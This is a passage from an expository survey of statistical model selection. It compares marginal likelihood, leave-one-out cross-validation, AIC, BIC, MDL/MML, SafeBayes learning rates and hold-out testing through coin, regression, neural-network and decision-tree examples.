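Gronau and Wagenmakers explain that giving both models the same training data helps the flexible one more, because the fair-coin model has no parameters to fit. They also found that leave-one-out results still depend on the prior. In the raven example, a prior that favours low probabilities of black can raise the limit on support for the law that all ravens are black from 1.4 to 7.2 bits. Under another common prior, each further black raven slightly reduces that support.

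In their reply, *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) accept the mathematics but not its importance. As evidence accumulates, the larger class concentrates on θ = 1/2, so the two models' forecasts converge. They see little difference between reporting that the fair coin is best and reporting that the larger class is best with θ close to 1/2. For prediction, they usually prefer the larger class, provided it passes separate checks, because it is less likely to understate uncertainty.

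They also object that the examples assume one candidate is exactly true, which is rare in practice, and argue that researchers should never read a leave-one-out score without its margin of error. They admit that this margin makes small differences hard to detect, and call that difficulty "the price we pay for not trusting any model".

Vehtari and colleagues recommend stacking, which mixes the candidates' forecasts in the proportions that would have best predicted the left-out observations. In the raven example, stacking gives all the weight to the law, however few ravens have been observed. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, find this implausible and ask whether seeing two white swans should firmly establish that all swans are white.

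They also give a case with 20 tosses, 10 of them heads, and three classes, which put θ below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the middle class a probability of 99%. Stacking gives it zero weight and gives each of the other two a weight of one half. When a head is left out, the remaining tosses contain 9 heads and 10 tails, so the middle class gives the missing head a probability of 0.479, slightly under half. The low and high classes give it 0.221 and 0.776, which average 0.498. The mixture forecasts well, but its weights are not a sensible guide to where θ lies.

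The two sides want answers to different questions. Someone who only wants to forecast loses almost nothing by using the larger class. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, the fair coin leads by 1.44 bits under leave-one-out cross-validation, or 0.00014 bits per toss. Psychologists like Gronau and Wagenmakers often want to know whether an effect is exactly zero, and for them it matters that the evidence can accumulate. But the marginal likelihood favours the fair coin by 6.3 bits only because the larger class predicted worse along the way, and nearly half of that lead arose in the first 100 tosses if those were also evenly split. A different prior would have changed those early losses, so the evidence for the fair coin is evidence against the larger class with one particular prior on θ.

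### When marginal likelihood picks the worse predictor

Early losses can also make the better predictor look worse for a long time. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of nine pairs of sine and cosine waves, with the faster waves much weaker. They compared a model class with all nine pairs to one with only three. Both classes used a prior that gave every wave the same expected strength.

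The nine-pair class predicted each new point better from about the fiftieth point onwards. But its early predictions were so poor that the marginal likelihood on the full 100 points favoured the three-pair class by about 36 bits. It would have continued to favour the three-pair class, the worse predictor by then, until there were 297 points.

Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, which can differ greatly from how well the trained model will predict. They still recommend it for testing fixed hypotheses. General relativity, for example, made a definite prediction about Mercury's orbit, while its rivals could have accommodated many other orbits. For choosing among trained models they propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first m − 1 terms of the sum:

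log P(xₘ, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁).

When the preparatory phase used 85 of the 100 points, the criterion chose all nine pairs. Correcting the prior so that faster waves were weaker, as they really were, also let the nine-pair class predict well with few points and with many. The original failure came from a poor prior, and a researcher who knew enough to correct it would not have needed to drop any terms.

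They also ranked 25 neural networks that classify small photographs. When the prior held the networks' weights close to zero, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on test images. When the prior was loose, they tended to be less accurate, although the choice of prior had little effect on accuracy. Networks with a higher conditional marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate under both priors, except for some of the largest networks, which were overconfident.

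This evidence is weaker than the curve example, because nobody can compute the exact marginal likelihood of a large network. Lotfi and colleagues used an approximation that covers only one of the many good settings of the weights and penalises every parameter. The approximation may have caused some of the reversal.

Their conditional score does not prevent every kind of overfitting. If a researcher tunes the prior until the data look probable under it, a badly overfitted curve can get an excellent marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues produced such a case by training a small neural network to serve as the centre of the prior. Skipping the first terms does not help, because the tuning has already used the data that the later terms score. The biologist who invented a one-bit code for a complicated rule after seeing the photographs made the same mistake.

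### Describing a neural network without sending its weights

Large neural networks seem to be a hard case for description length, since they can have more parameters than there are labels to explain. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of a set of images to someone who already has the images. They used 60,000 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10), each with one of ten labels. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

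Their sequential code works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a network design, a training method and the random numbers that training will use.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels at 3.3 bits each.
3. Both train the network on those labels and get identical weights.
4. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next block, and Bob uses the same predictions to decode it.
5. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat step 4 until none are left.

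Alice never sends a weight. The table compares the lengths in thousands of bits:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Sequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational code was designed to give short descriptions, and it saves space by describing each weight only roughly. The sequential code was still much shorter, and the networks that did best under it were also more accurate on test images (93.3% against 66.5% on CIFAR-10). A network with many parameters can therefore still give a short description. The result also distinguishes learning from memorising, because fitting random labels perfectly doesn't help a network predict the next random label, so the code gets no shorter.

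Early losses are a problem here as well. After 1,000 images, one large network needed less than 3.3 bits to encode each new CIFAR-10 label, but its total code length did not fall below that of the code without a model until 5,000 images. Blier and Ollivier reduced these early losses by letting the code switch between models as the data accumulated.

Researchers now estimate how much a network has learned by taking the total length of the sequential code and subtracting the code length of the same labels under the final network. On a graph of the loss during training, the difference is the area between the curve and its final level. For the coin, the same subtraction gives 3.0 bits for learning θ, close to the 3.3 bits that the two-part code uses to state it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies this method to networks' preference for simple patterns, retraining only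 once per block of examples because the exact calculation would require training a new network for every example.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction, taken from a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, to estimate how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. The losses come from an ordinary training run, in which the network predicts each batch before training on it. The paper describes the estimate as crude and not rigorous. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the total code length as the information in a data set relative to a particular learning algorithm, so the same labels can contain more information for one algorithm than for another.

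Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the sequential code must contain a description of the network, since Bob ends up with one. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves a version of this claim by showing that the regret of the sequential code is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters. This length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm induces on the given inputs, so parameters have a short description if the algorithm is likely to produce them. The same network can therefore have a short description under one training method and a long one under another, much as the description length of a hypothesis depends on the programming language.

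## When the true model is among the candidates and when it is not

Identifying the process that produced the data can require a different method from predicting well, no matter how much data there is. A method is consistent if, whenever at least one candidate class contains the true process, the chance of selecting the smallest such class approaches 1 as data accumulate. A method is efficient if, as data accumulate, the model it selects predicts about as well as the best candidate fitted to the same data. BIC and most MDL methods are usually consistent. AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation often are not, but they tend to predict better when the true process is more complicated than any candidate.

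### A fair coin and a slightly biased one

Suppose a coin is exactly fair, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which the count of heads in n tosses differs from n/2. The fitted coin then saves about 0.72z² bits over the fair coin. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, z is 2 and the saving is 2.9 bits. AIC's penalty is 1.44 bits, so AIC selects the coin of unknown bias when z² exceeds 2. BIC's penalty is ½ log₂ n bits, so BIC selects it when z² exceeds ln n.

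For a fair coin, z follows nearly the same bell curve whatever n is, and z² exceeds 2 about 16% of the time. AIC therefore makes this mistake about as often after a million tosses as after a thousand. (At exactly 100 tosses the figure is 13%, because the number of heads must be whole.) BIC's threshold rises with n, so its error rate falls from about 3% at 100 tosses to 0.02% at a million.

Now suppose the true bias is 0.51. Someone who predicts with the fair coin wastes

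0.51 log₂ 1.02 + 0.49 log₂ 0.98 = 0.00029 bits

on every toss. Someone who predicts with a coin fitted to n tosses wastes about 0.72/n bits per toss on average, because the estimate is slightly off. The two are equal at about 2,500 tosses, and from then on the fitted coin predicts better.

The criteria take longer to select it. Ignoring what the fitted coin gains by fitting noise, its lead over the fair coin is about 0.00029n bits. That reaches AIC's 1.44 bits at about 5,000 tosses and BIC's ½ log₂ n bits at about 25,000. At those points each criterion has about an even chance of selecting the coin of unknown bias, as the table shows:

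| Tosses | Fair coin: AIC wrong | Fair coin: BIC wrong | Bias 0.51: AIC right | Bias 0.51: BIC right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 16% | 0.5% | 35% | 4% |
| 5,000 | 16% | 0.4% | 50% | 7% |
| 25,000 | 16% | 0.1% | 96% | 49% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.07% | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

Fitting noise adds an average of 0.72 bits to the fitted coin's lead. With that included, the fitted coin's average AIC score becomes the better one at 2,500 tosses, exactly when the fitted coin starts to predict better.

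Neither the delay nor the false alarms harm predictions much here. Predicting with the fair-coin model from toss 2,500 to toss 25,000 loses less than 5 bits in total. AIC's false alarms on a fair coin lose about 0.00004 bits per toss at 10,000 tosses. But for someone who wants to know whether the coin is fair, AIC wrongly calls a fair coin biased about one time in six, and more tosses don't lower that rate.

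### Many small effects

BIC's preference for simpler models hurts prediction more when there are many small effects to miss. *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) compares a model with one mean for all groups to a model with a separate mean for each. Suppose four pupils are tested at each of 1,000 schools, and scores within a school have a standard deviation of 10 points. The four pupils' average score will typically differ from their school's true average by about 10/√4 = 5 points. Separate means therefore predict better when the schools' true averages typically differ from the overall average by more than 5 points.

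AIC begins to select separate means at that same point. BIC doesn't do so until the typical difference is 13.5 points, or 19 points with a million schools. As Shao notes, if the number of schools grows while the number of pupils in each stays fixed, BIC ends up selecting the single mean whether or not the schools differ. If the number of schools stays fixed and the number of pupils grows, BIC selects the right class, but AIC may not. More generally, Shao found that methods like BIC are valid when some true class has a fixed number of parameters, and methods like AIC are valid when none does.

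### What cross-validation can and cannot achieve

Leave-one-out cross-validation matches AIC in large samples, so it also rejects a fair coin about 16% of the time. *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* (Stone, 1977) derives this match for model classes that contain the true model. If the class doesn't contain it, the two penalties can differ. For example, if a researcher estimates a mean but assumes the noise has half its true standard deviation, leave-one-out's effective penalty is four times as large as AIC's.

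*Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (Shao, 1993) found that holding out more data restores consistency, but only if the held-out share approaches 100% as the sample grows. The paper calls this "a somewhat shocking discovery", but the fair coin helps explain it. If θ is fitted to m of the n tosses, the fitted coin loses on average about 0.72/m bits to the fair coin on each held-out toss, or 0.72(n − m)/m bits in total. Holding out half the tosses therefore gives the fair coin an average lead of only 0.72 bits, however large n is. Fitting on 1,000 of 10,000 tosses raises the lead to 6.5 bits. For the lead to grow without limit, m/n must approach zero.

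However, small training sets make real effects harder to find. A model that estimates a coin's bias from 1,000 tosses predicts worse, on average, than one that assumes the coin is fair, even when the true probability of heads is 0.51. The statistician Yuhong Yang later showed that the training set can be about as large as the test set if at least one of the competing methods learns slowly, as flexible curve-fitting methods do.

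Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that no criterion can settle the choice between the two by combining their full strengths. A consistent criterion cannot also be minimax-rate optimal, which would require its worst-case prediction error to shrink as fast as that of any method.

A coin example illustrates the idea behind the theorem. As tosses accumulate, a consistent criterion must reject the fair-coin model less and less often when it is true, so the value of z² it requires must grow without limit. If a coin's bias falls just short of that requirement, the criterion keeps the fair-coin model, which predicts much worse than a fitted one. For BIC, the loss is about ln n times as large, or 10 times at 25,000 tosses, and this ratio keeps growing. The bias that causes this loss changes with the sample size, so BIC still gets any one coin right eventually.

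*Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes a partial solution. A researcher first uses the data to judge whether a true model of fixed size is among the candidates, applying BIC if so and AIC if not. When the data allow that judgment, the method is efficient in both situations. Yang's theorem implies that if the method is also consistent, it must still do badly in some borderline cases.

### Catching up and switching

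Some of the delay comes from adding up past losses, which can keep the better predictor behind for a long time. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon. They had two model classes predict Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The first used only the preceding character, and the second used the preceding two.

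The first class had fewer probabilities to learn. It predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The second class then predicted better, by about 0.19 bits per character, but did not catch up until about character 310,000. Over those 210,000 characters, Bayesian averaging still relied on the first class.

Their remedy is to place the prior on sequences of models instead of single models. For example, one sequence might use the first class for 100,000 characters and the second from then on. If the prior spreads the switching point evenly over the first 310,000 characters, specifying it takes log₂ 310,000, or about 18 bits, far fewer than the 40,000 that switching saves. Bayes' rule then weighs all such sequences, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the data times the number of models.

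Van Erven and colleagues prove that this method is consistent and achieves the best possible rate of learning in several settings, and they say it resolves the dilemma between AIC and BIC. Yang's theorem still holds, because it concerns the worst case at each sample size, while their general results concern the average loss over all sample sizes so far, which is an easier standard to meet. For the coin with bias 0.51, BIC's delay wastes 5 bits, fewer than the 7 or so that Laplace's rule needs to learn θ over 25,000 tosses. Someone who must make a single forecast after 10,000 tosses can't average the loss over other forecasts.

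### Inference as a goal of its own

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended AIC in 1994 as a way to achieve predictive accuracy, which Forster treats as the goal of science. In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) reply that finding the most probable theory matters at least as much. They defend Minimum Message Length (MML), a Bayesian relative of MDL developed largely by the computer scientist Chris Wallace. MML bases its two-part code on the researcher's prior beliefs.

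In the strict version, the researcher writes the codebook before seeing any data. For 100 coin tosses and a uniform prior, the best codebook contains ten estimates of θ. It assigns the estimate 0.41 to any count from 33 to 49 heads. The mirror-image codebook is equally short and assigns 0.59 to 60 heads. The estimates are about as coarse as those in the first section's two-part code, for the same reason.

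Dowe and colleagues argue that aiming only at prediction can prevent a researcher from finding the truth, and cite the Neyman–Scott problem. Suppose an instrument measures thousands of objects twice each, with the same noise variance throughout. Together, the pairs determine that variance almost exactly. But the best variance for predicting a third measurement of an object from the mean of its first two is 1.5 times the noise variance, because that mean is itself uncertain. It would be wrong to report this figure as the instrument's noise variance, no matter how many objects were measured. A defender of prediction can reply that a forecaster need not confuse the two quantities, but a forecaster who keeps them apart has accepted that the noise is worth estimating separately.

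They also give an informal argument that MML always finds the truth eventually. If the first part of the shortest message left out some of the pattern in the data, the second part would contain regularities and could be shorter. If the first part included noise, the message would contain the same information twice. So the first part must contain the whole pattern and nothing else. The argument assumes that the code can express the true pattern, which it cannot do when every candidate is false.

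### When every candidate is false

Misspecification can make Bayesian methods very confident for no reason. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives one candidate a lead of about 58 bits, or odds of more than 10^17 to 1. An equal mixture of the two would have given the correct probability, 0.5, on every toss.

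More data weaken the influence of a prior on the parameters of a fixed class, but they don't generally fix misspecification, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. Many statisticians have nevertheless expected Bayesian inference to settle on the candidate closest to the truth, meaning the one with the lowest expected log loss. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) constructed a simple regression problem in which it fails to do so at any ordinary sample size.

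They tossed a fair coin for each data point. For heads, they drew 50 predictors at random and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. For tails, they set every predictor and the outcome to zero. The candidates were linear regressions on the first p predictors, with p from 0 to 50. All of them assumed equal noise at every point, which was false because about half the points had none. The class with four predictors still contained the correct formula for the average outcome and the candidate with the lowest expected log loss and squared error.

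Standard Bayesian regression gave most of its weight to classes with many superfluous predictors, although the prior favoured small ones. It predicted badly, as measured by squared error, and underestimated its own errors. When the experimenters spread the same overall noise evenly over all the points, it worked very well. In the misspecified case it recovered only with much more data, and it needed more with 100 predictors than with 50. This suggests that it would never recover with unlimited predictors, though the experiments can't prove that. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems choosing the number of predictors.

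The failure comes from averaging. Every predictor is zero at the easy points, so uncertainty about the coefficients does not affect the forecast there. A large class can therefore assume little noise and give a very narrow forecast at these points, while uncertainty about its many coefficients widens the forecast elsewhere. The averaged forecast resembles one with unequal noise, which no single candidate can represent.

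This can greatly reduce log loss. Let v be the overall noise variance, which the best single candidate uses everywhere. A forecaster who used v/4 at the easy points and the correct 2v at the others would lower the loss by about 0.6 bits per point. In one run, the Bayesian average was more than 43 bits ahead of the best candidate after about 90 points. If the prior and the candidates had been right, the probability of such a lead would have been less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

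The short description therefore correctly indicated low log loss, and they say standard Bayes is fine for someone who wants only that. But low log loss guarantees low squared error only for individual candidates, not for an average of them. The average predicted the outcome badly because most of the regressions in it were bad.

### Lowering the learning rate

Their repair is to make the data count for less. A generalised posterior multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power η, called the learning rate:

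posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(data | θ)^η.

Setting η = 1 gives the usual Bayes' rule, and η = 0 means learning nothing. Suppose a clerk records every coin toss twice. The usual rule treats 50 tosses as 100 and becomes too confident, and η = ½ corrects this exactly. In the regression problem the right rate is not so obvious, so Grünwald and van Ommen choose it by a sequential test called SafeBayes:

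1. List some rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order and compute the posterior from the points so far.
3. Calculate each candidate's log loss on the next point, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
4. Add up the averages for each rate, and choose the rate with the lowest total.

Step 3 averages the candidates' separate losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian scoring averages their forecasts before taking the logarithm. If two equally weighted candidates give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, ordinary scoring averages these to 0.5, a loss of 1 bit. Step 3 averages their separate losses of 0.15 and 3.32 bits, which gives 1.74 bits. A rate can therefore score well in step 3 only if it gives most of the weight to candidates that are good individually. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian scoring left it too high and did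 not solve the problem.

SafeBayes performed far better than standard Bayes in the misspecified regression and only slightly worse in the correctly specified one. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be "evil", and the effect is smaller when the easy points have a little noise. But they cite a study by Rianne de Heide that found the same overfitting, and the same improvement with SafeBayes, in real data on temperatures at Seattle's airport and air pollution in London.

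The repair has weaknesses too. The chosen rate depends on the order of the data, even when the order is meaningless, and Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that proofs that the repair works need restrictive conditions. Leave-one-out with squared error also chose a good rate for predicting outcomes, but it doesn't estimate how large the errors will be. Leave-one-out with log loss did terribly. So testing on held-out data also failed when it used a different measure from the one that mattered.

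Lower learning rates also matter for the MML argument. In an earlier version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) note that general consistency theorems for two-part codes hold for every η below 1 but need extra assumptions at η = 1. Dowe and colleagues do not mention these assumptions in their informal argument.

Recent work treats the generalised posterior as a method in its own right. Jewson describes the usual posterior as the distribution over θ that minimises the expected log loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. This definition doesn't require any candidate to be true, and it lets a statistician replace log loss with another measure, such as one that gives outliers less influence. With a bell-curve model, an observation ten standard deviations from the mean adds about 72 bits more log loss than one at the mean, so it can change the fit considerably.

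There is still no agreed way to set the learning rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) cites a comparison by Wu and Martin in which no method dealt with severe misspecification in every case, and *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) proposes another method. The methods are also designed for different aims, such as better predictions or intervals that contain the right value as often as they should. The rate may hardly matter for predictions once data are plentiful. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a proof that the predictions approach those of the best-fitting model as the sample grows.

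For intervals, Jewson notes that one rate can't generally correct the uncertainty about every parameter. If the clerk records one coin's tosses twice and another's only once, η = ½ is right for the first coin and too low for the second. It is better to find out how the clerk records the tosses. Grünwald and van Ommen likewise say that, for someone who wants to understand the data, a selected rate well below 1 is mainly a warning that the model needs changing. In their regression problem, that would mean letting the noise differ between points.

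## Direct comparisons of simplicity criteria with cross-validation

To find out which method chooses better with a few hundred or a few thousand cases, researchers have given several methods the same data and measured the true error of the models they selected. Statisticians can't work this out from proofs about consistency and misspecification, which describe very large samples or deliberately awkward problems.

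### Recovering stripes from noisy labels

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, divided the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 equal stripes, labeled alternately yes and no. They drew m points at random and flipped each label with probability η. The learner had to recover the stripes from these noisy labels. Class d contains every function that switches label at most d times. A fast program finds the function in each class that mislabels the fewest points, so the learner only has to choose d.

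They compared three ways of choosing it:

- MDL describes the function by naming the points at which it switches, and then names the points it mislabels. Per example, this takes about H(d/m) + H(e) bits, where e is the training error and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).
- The capacity penalty, a variant of Vapnik's, adds (d/m)(1 + √(1 + em/d)) to the training error. Kearns and colleagues dropped a logarithmic factor from the original because it made the method uncompetitive.
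- Hold-out testing fits each class to 90% of the examples and selects the d with the fewest mistakes on the other 10%.

With 20% noise, MDL had the lowest true error up to nearly 1,000 examples. From there to about 2,500, the capacity penalty was best and MDL was much worse. Hold-out testing came second in both ranges. With more examples, all three methods did about equally well, with hold-out testing slightly behind. Its error was always fairly close to the lowest.

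MDL did badly in the middle range because it selected a function that fitted every noisy label. Two neighbouring points in the same stripe have different labels if exactly one of them was flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Fitting all 2,000 labels therefore takes about 676 switches instead of 100. The table gives approximate scores for 2,000 examples, and the lowest score wins:

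| Function | Training error | MDL (bits) | Capacity penalty plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switches | 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| The true 100 switches | 0.20 | 2,017 | 0.36 |
| 676 switches, fitting every label | 0 | 1,846 | 0.68 |

At 4,000 examples, the true function has the shorter description, by about 90 bits, and MDL's error falls sharply. On small samples, the capacity penalty has the opposite problem and selects too few switches. At 500 examples, it gives the true function a score of about 0.68, which is worse than the score for a function with no switches, and it selects about 40 switches. Fitting every label does less harm at that sample size, because a function with 40 switches can't follow 100 stripes.

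With more noise, MDL kept overfitting at larger sample sizes. The three methods performed similarly without noise, but with 40% noise MDL was still fitting every label at 15,000 examples. Adjusting the penalties did not help overall. Halving the capacity penalty improved results on small samples but caused overfitting on larger ones. Multiplying MDL's complexity term by 1.25 made it choose a model with no switches until there were nearly 2,000 examples.

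### Was it a fair test of MDL?

Kearns and colleagues call their rule "MDL-inspired" and say that other codes might do better. *Finding Outpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences* (Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues, 1999) identified an inefficiency in the original code and repeated the comparison with a revised version. *An Optimal Approach to Mining Boolean Functions from Noisy Data* (Viswanathan and Wallace, 2003) reports that Wallace's Minimum Message Length (MML) method beat all three original methods on the same task at various noise levels.

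The original code records each switch to the exact example, although the labels are too noisy to locate it that precisely. With 2,000 examples, rounding each of the 100 switches to the nearest five would shorten their description by about 250 bits but add about 130 bits for extra mistakes. The net saving of about 120 bits is more than two thirds of the gap in the table. The function that fits every label can't save bits this way because it relies on exact positions. *Change-Point Estimation Using New Minimum Message Length Approximations* (Fitzgibbon, Dowe and Allison, 2002) likewise notes that the coding of such switch points affects which model is selected.

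So the experiment is stronger evidence against one code than against description length in general. But a researcher with real data would not have known that the code was poor. Hold-out testing did not need a code and stayed close to the best method throughout.

### How much hold-out testing can lose

That performance was not a peculiarity of the stripes. Kearns and colleagues proved that if a fraction γ of the examples is held out, then with probability at least 1 − δ

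error of hold-out on m examples ≤ error of rival on (1 − γ)m examples + a constant × √[ln(m/δ) / γm].

The rival can be any method that chooses from the same classes, provided it never selects an extremely large d. The last term allows for chance error in the test scores. Suppose the biologist with 10,000 photographs holds out 2,000 to choose among 20 sizes of tree. By the union bound given earlier, all 20 test scores are within 0.041 of the true errors with 95% confidence. The selected tree's true error is then at most about 8 percentage points higher than that of any tree a rival could choose from the 20.

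The other loss comes from fitting the trees to 8,000 photographs instead of 10,000. It is usually small, but it can be large if accuracy jumps somewhere between those two sample sizes. Suppose the correct label is yes when an odd number of certain features are present, a rule called a parity. With slightly too few examples, many parities fit them all, and the one the learner chooses usually predicts no better than a coin toss. A few more examples rule out all but the correct parity. If that happens between 8,000 and 10,000 photographs, holding out 2,000 leaves too few to identify it.

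The guarantee covers a single split. Kearns and colleagues expected that repeated splits would often do at least as well, but could not prove it.

### Two problems that defeat every fixed penalty

They also proved a limit on penalty rules that score each candidate using only its training error and d/m, with the score rising as either increases, and select the candidate with the lowest score. For every sample size, there are two problems such that any rule of this kind does much worse than the best candidate on at least one of them, while hold-out testing can do well on both.

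The following figures illustrate the construction for 100,000 examples. In the noise problem, the true label is always no, but noise flips 45% of the labels. The candidates are the striped functions from the experiment. The parity problem has no noise, and the true label depends on whether an odd number of the first 50,000 features are present. Class d contains the parities that use only the first d features. All the candidates are right on one very common input. On the other inputs, any parity that leaves out one of the 50,000 features is right only half the time. If the common input makes up 40% of the cases, such a parity has an error of 0.30.

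| Problem and candidate | Training error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: no switches | 0.45 | 0 |
| Noise: about 50,000 switches | 0 | 0.45 |
| Parity: no features | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Parity: 50,000 features | 0 | 0 |

To solve the parity problem, a rule must score "no error, complexity 50,000" better than "error 0.30, complexity 0". In the noise problem, the simple candidate has a training error of 0.45, so its score is even worse and the rule selects a complex candidate instead. A rule that penalises complexity enough to avoid this mistake selects the useless simple candidate in the parity problem. The full proof also covers the values of d in between. Hold-out testing succeeds because it measures how the extra complexity affects predictions on new data, which differs between the two problems.

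Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the problems have to be tuned to the sample size and that parities are unusual. The theorem also rules out a universal penalty on d, but not description length with a code suited to each class of rule. There are about 2^100,000 ways to place 50,000 switches among 100,000 points, but only 2^50,000 parities of 50,000 features. With suitable codes, the simple candidate in the noise problem takes about 99,300 bits and the complex one about 100,000. In the parity problem, the simple candidate takes about 88,100 bits and the complex one 50,000, so MDL selects correctly both times. The stripes show what can happen when the code is less suitable.

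### Decision trees with extra branches

Studies of decision trees compare simple and complex models directly, rather than comparing a simplicity criterion with cross-validation. Webb's *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996) tested the claim, which Domingos rejects, that the simpler of two classifiers with the same fit will usually be more accurate on new cases. Webb started with trees from C4.5, a standard program, and added branches only in regions that contained no training examples, so the trees still classified every training example as before.

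In Webb's illustration, C4.5 labels everything with A ≤ 5 as positive, on the evidence of three positive examples, none of which has B > 5. All five examples in the data set with B > 5 are negative, so a case with A ≤ 5 and B > 5 resembles three positive examples in one respect and five negative ones in another. Webb's program uses Laplace's rule to estimate the reliability of each label, which gives 4/5 = 0.80 for positive and 6/7 = 0.86 for negative. It therefore adds a branch that labels such cases negative.

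Webb ran both versions on 13 public data sets, each split at random 100 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. C4.5 also produces a pruned tree, from which it has removed branches that seem unlikely to reduce errors. The table gives the average percentage of test cases classified correctly, with (+) or (−) for a statistically significant gain or loss from the added branches:

| Data set | Unpruned | Unpruned, with added branches | Pruned | Pruned, with added branches |
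|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 94.1 | 94.4 (+) | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 72.8 | 74.4 (+) | 74.1 | 74.8 (+) |
| Credit rating | 82.2 | 83.0 (+) | 84.1 | 84.6 (+) |
| Discordant results | 98.6 | 98.6 (+) | 98.8 | 98.8 (+) |
| Echocardiogram | 72.0 | 73.5 (+) | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| Glass type | 74.0 | 75.3 (+) | 74.4 | 75.4 (+) |
| Hepatitis | 79.6 | 80.8 (+) | 79.9 | 80.7 (+) |
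| Heart disease, Hungary | 77.0 | 77.4 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Hypothyroid | 99.5 | 99.5 (−) | 99.5 | 99.5 (−) |
| Iris | 95.4 | 95.7 (+) | 95.4 | 95.7 |
| New thyroid | 89.9 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| Diabetes, Pima | 70.2 | 71.3 (+) | 72.2 | 72.8 (+) |
| Sick euthyroid | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

The added branches made most trees about 50% larger. Accuracy rose significantly in 15 of the 26 comparisons, by at most 1.6 percentage points. It fell significantly in two, both on the hypothyroid data and by only 0.05 points. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because they treat 100 overlapping splits of one data set as independent. Still, average accuracy was higher with the added branches on 12 of the 13 data sets.

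The same table also contains evidence for smaller trees. Pruning raised accuracy by an average of about 0.9 points, more than the added branches did. For credit rating, pruning cut the average tree from 118 nodes to 51 and raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.1%. Adding branches to the pruned tree then increased its size to 78 nodes and its accuracy to 84.6%. Pruning doesn't test Webb's claim, since it changes how the tree fits the training data, but these results show that removing some branches and adding others can improve a tree.

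Webb concludes that the results count against using the size of a written rule as a guide to its accuracy, but don't support complexity for its own sake, and that simple rules remain easier to understand and use. Webb adds that neither MDL nor MML with its usual prior would have added these branches, which casts some doubt on whether those priors lead to accurate predictions. A code that gave short descriptions to trees that treat similar cases alike might have added them.

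### When the smallest tree is best

Webb compared only a few of the many trees that fit the training examples. In the earlier *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani avoided this limitation by using a massively parallel computer to build every tree that fit their training examples. This was possible because five yes-or-no features give only 32 possible cases. The true rule was "(X and Y and Z) or (A and B)", which takes a tree of at least eight nodes. In each of 100 trials, they trained on 20 cases and tested on the other 12.

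Trees with five nodes were more accurate on average than trees with four, and trees with seven were more accurate than trees with six. Average error then rose steadily from seven nodes to 16. The smallest trees that fitted the data were too small to express the true rule, which needs at least eight nodes. For example, a tree with fewer than eight nodes that fits 31 of the 32 cases must get the last one wrong.

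Tree size still helped predict accuracy. On average, 377 trees with eight nodes fitted the training examples, and 4.7% of them were entirely correct, compared with 1.3% of the roughly 5,070 fitting trees with 13 nodes. When Murphy and Pazzani randomly picked two fitting trees of different sizes, the smaller tree was more accurate more often than the larger one. For two simpler true rules, "A" and "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate on average.

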